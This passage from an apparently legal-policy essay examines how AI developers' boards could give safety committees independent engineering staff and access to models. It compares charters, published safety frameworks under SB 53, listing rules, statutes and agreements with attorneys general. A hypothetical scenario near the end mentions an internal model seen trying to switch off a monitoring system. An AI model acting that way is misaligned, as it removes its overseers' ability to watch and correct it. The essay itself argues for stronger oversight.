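However, the audit tests whether the developer complied with the law, including its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. The auditor may also come only once a year and look mainly at what has already happened, while a committee may have to decide on a new model every few months. Engineers who know the company could tell the committee whether the auditor had looked in the right places, and the auditor's published report would give outsiders some way to check whether the engineers had become complacent.

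### Ways to give the staff legal force

*Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026) introduces a podcast in which the legal scholars Kevin Frazier and Roberto Tallarita discuss what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts with profit. The same question is useful for comparing the ways a committee could get its staff.

| Route | Who has to agree | Which developers it would bind | Who could undo it |
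|---|---|---|---|
| Committee charter | A majority of the board | The one that adopts it | The same board |
| Published safety framework | The developer | The one that publishes it | The developer, with a public explanation |
| Listing rule | A stock exchange and the SEC | Listed developers, perhaps not controlled companies | The exchange, with the SEC's approval |
| Federal statute like Section 10A(m) | Congress and, normally, the president | Those Congress chose to cover | Congress |
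| State law | A legislature and, normally, the governor | Those operating in the state | The legislature, or Congress by overriding it |
| Agreement with an attorney general | The developer and the attorney general | The one that signs it | Normally the two of them together |

A charter amendment is the quickest option but also the weakest. It would be easiest to pass at a company whose directors do not all owe their seats to management. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally has the right to elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public. If those directors agreed, they could adopt the amendment without any other director's vote.

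That assumes the seats are filled. In early October 2026, before the share sale, the board had seven seats, four of them for the trust, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). One of the four was vacant. If the trust's three directors had voted against the other three, the vote would have been tied, and the chief executive had the right to break ties.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust itself looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. An older essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, cites OpenAI to warn that real power in an AI company may not match what is on paper. That warning also applies to committee charters. Putting the clauses in the certificate of incorporation would make them firmer, but at Anthropic the founders would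 probably have the decisive say, because their special share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters.

SB 53 offers an easy way to strengthen a charter, though nobody seems to have tried it. A large developer must comply with its own published framework, which must describe its governance practices. If the developer promised in its framework that the safety committee could hire engineers and give them access to every frontier model, breaking that promise would probably break the law, and the state's attorney general could seek a penalty. The developer could withdraw the promise, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. New York's Act works in much the same way and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million after the first violation. These sums are trivial for such companies, which would be deterred more by having to explain publicly why the directors'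 engineers no longer need access to the models.

A listing rule would be firmer than a charter, but it would not cover OpenAI's safety committee, because that committee belongs to the nonprofit. It might also exempt controlled companies, as the rule on compensation committees does. A rule with that exemption would not bind Anthropic, whose filing describes it as a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules, or Meta, which is also a controlled company.

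Congress could write a stronger provision by starting from Section 10A(m) and changing a few words. It would have to name a safety committee, let it "engage and employ" staff, extend the funding to computing power and add a right of access like the one in Illinois. It would also need a different means of enforcement, because private companies can't be delisted. The states' thresholds for computing power and revenue would be a natural way to decide which developers it covered.

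State legislatures could pass something similar sooner, but it might conflict with the rule that courts generally apply the law of the state where a company is incorporated to its internal affairs. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so a California law requiring their boards to staff a committee in a particular way would invite a lawsuit. A law that only required the framework to state whether the directors have their own technical staff, and what those staff may see, would fit more easily with the existing statutes. Most developers would presumably be reluctant to publish that their directors have no such staff.

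An agreement with an attorney general can be as detailed as the parties like, and California could ask to amend its memorandum with OpenAI to cover technical staff and access. But OpenAI's restructuring gave the state leverage that it doesn't have over Anthropic or Google. To get a similar agreement from either of them, it would have to wait for a lawsuit that the company wanted to settle.

### Six engineers and a refused request

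Suppose a hypothetical developer listed on Nasdaq has a safety committee of three independent directors, and the committee wants to hire six engineers. At an assumed $1 million a year each, the engineers would cost $6 million. Computing power, secure equipment and a part-time lawyer might add another $4 million, also an assumed figure, for a total of $10 million. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion, and $10 million is less than a hundredth of one percent of that. The committee would have more difficulty finding six good engineers willing to take the job than paying them.

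The committee's charter would need clauses along these lines:

- The committee may employ staff and hire advisers on the safety and security of any model, including models the company uses only internally.
- The company must pay the amount the committee sets, and must provide the computing power the staff need for their tests.
- The staff may see any model, log or test result and speak to any employee, with the same access as the company's own safety researchers.
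- Only the committee may appoint the staff, set their pay or dismiss them.
- The staff report to the committee in writing, and management may comment on a report but not change it.
- If management refuses a request, it must give written reasons within two working days, and the committee then decides.

The committee should think about the form of pay as well as the amount. AI companies pay many of their engineers largely in shares, and an engineer who holds shares gains from a successful release. Paying staff in cash would avoid this, but the amount might have to be large.

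In their fourth month, the engineers ask to test a new model that the company uses only for its own research. They have read in a quarterly summary that an employee saw it trying to switch off a monitoring system. The head of security refuses, arguing that the model is the company's most valuable asset and that every extra person with access makes theft more likely.

If the committee had only the audit committee's rights under Rule 10A-3, it might have no further recourse. The company has complied with the rule by paying the engineers, so it has nothing to report to Nasdaq.

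Under the charter, the head of security has to give written reasons for refusing access, and those reasons may be good. The committee could accept conditions like those Illinois allows for auditors, such as having its staff work in a locked room on the company's own machines and take no copies. Most disputes would probably end in a similar arrangement, because a head of security who has already let dozens of researchers use the model will find it hard to justify refusing six more people under those conditions.

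Suppose the chief executive backs the refusal anyway. A committee that can block releases has less leverage than usual, because the company isn't planning to release this model. The first clause therefore has to cover internal use, and a careful drafter would also let the committee suspend that use. The committee can next go to the full board, which can order the chief executive to comply. If a majority won't, the committee has more or less lost, since the same majority can rewrite the charter. The committee's members could still sue to inspect the records, but the company might well have replaced the model by the time a court ruled.

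If the board does support the committee and the chief executive still refuses, the directors can dismiss the chief executive, and Delaware law gives them wide discretion to do so. In *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas* (Laster 2026), the Court of Chancery considered the dismissal of Arthur T. Demoulas, who ran the New England grocery chain Market Basket and resisted oversight by its board. Three outside directors suspended him while a law firm investigated, and later dismissed him. The court held that they had acted in good faith and that the business judgment rule protected both decisions, even though the company was profitable.

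A previous Market Basket board dismissed Demoulas in 2014, citing among other things his failure to give it information. Employees walked out, customers stayed away for weeks, and the company lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and came close to bankruptcy. He was back in charge before the end of the year. OpenAI's directors had a similar experience when they dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. The three directors who later succeeded at Market Basket were a majority of a five-member board and had the backing of shareholders with more than half the votes. A safety committee of three on a board of nine would lack both a majority and that shareholder backing.

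If the developer had put the access clause in its published framework, the refusal would probably violate SB 53. The engineers, as covered employees, could then also report it to California's attorney general without the committee's permission, and the company could not lawfully punish them for doing so.
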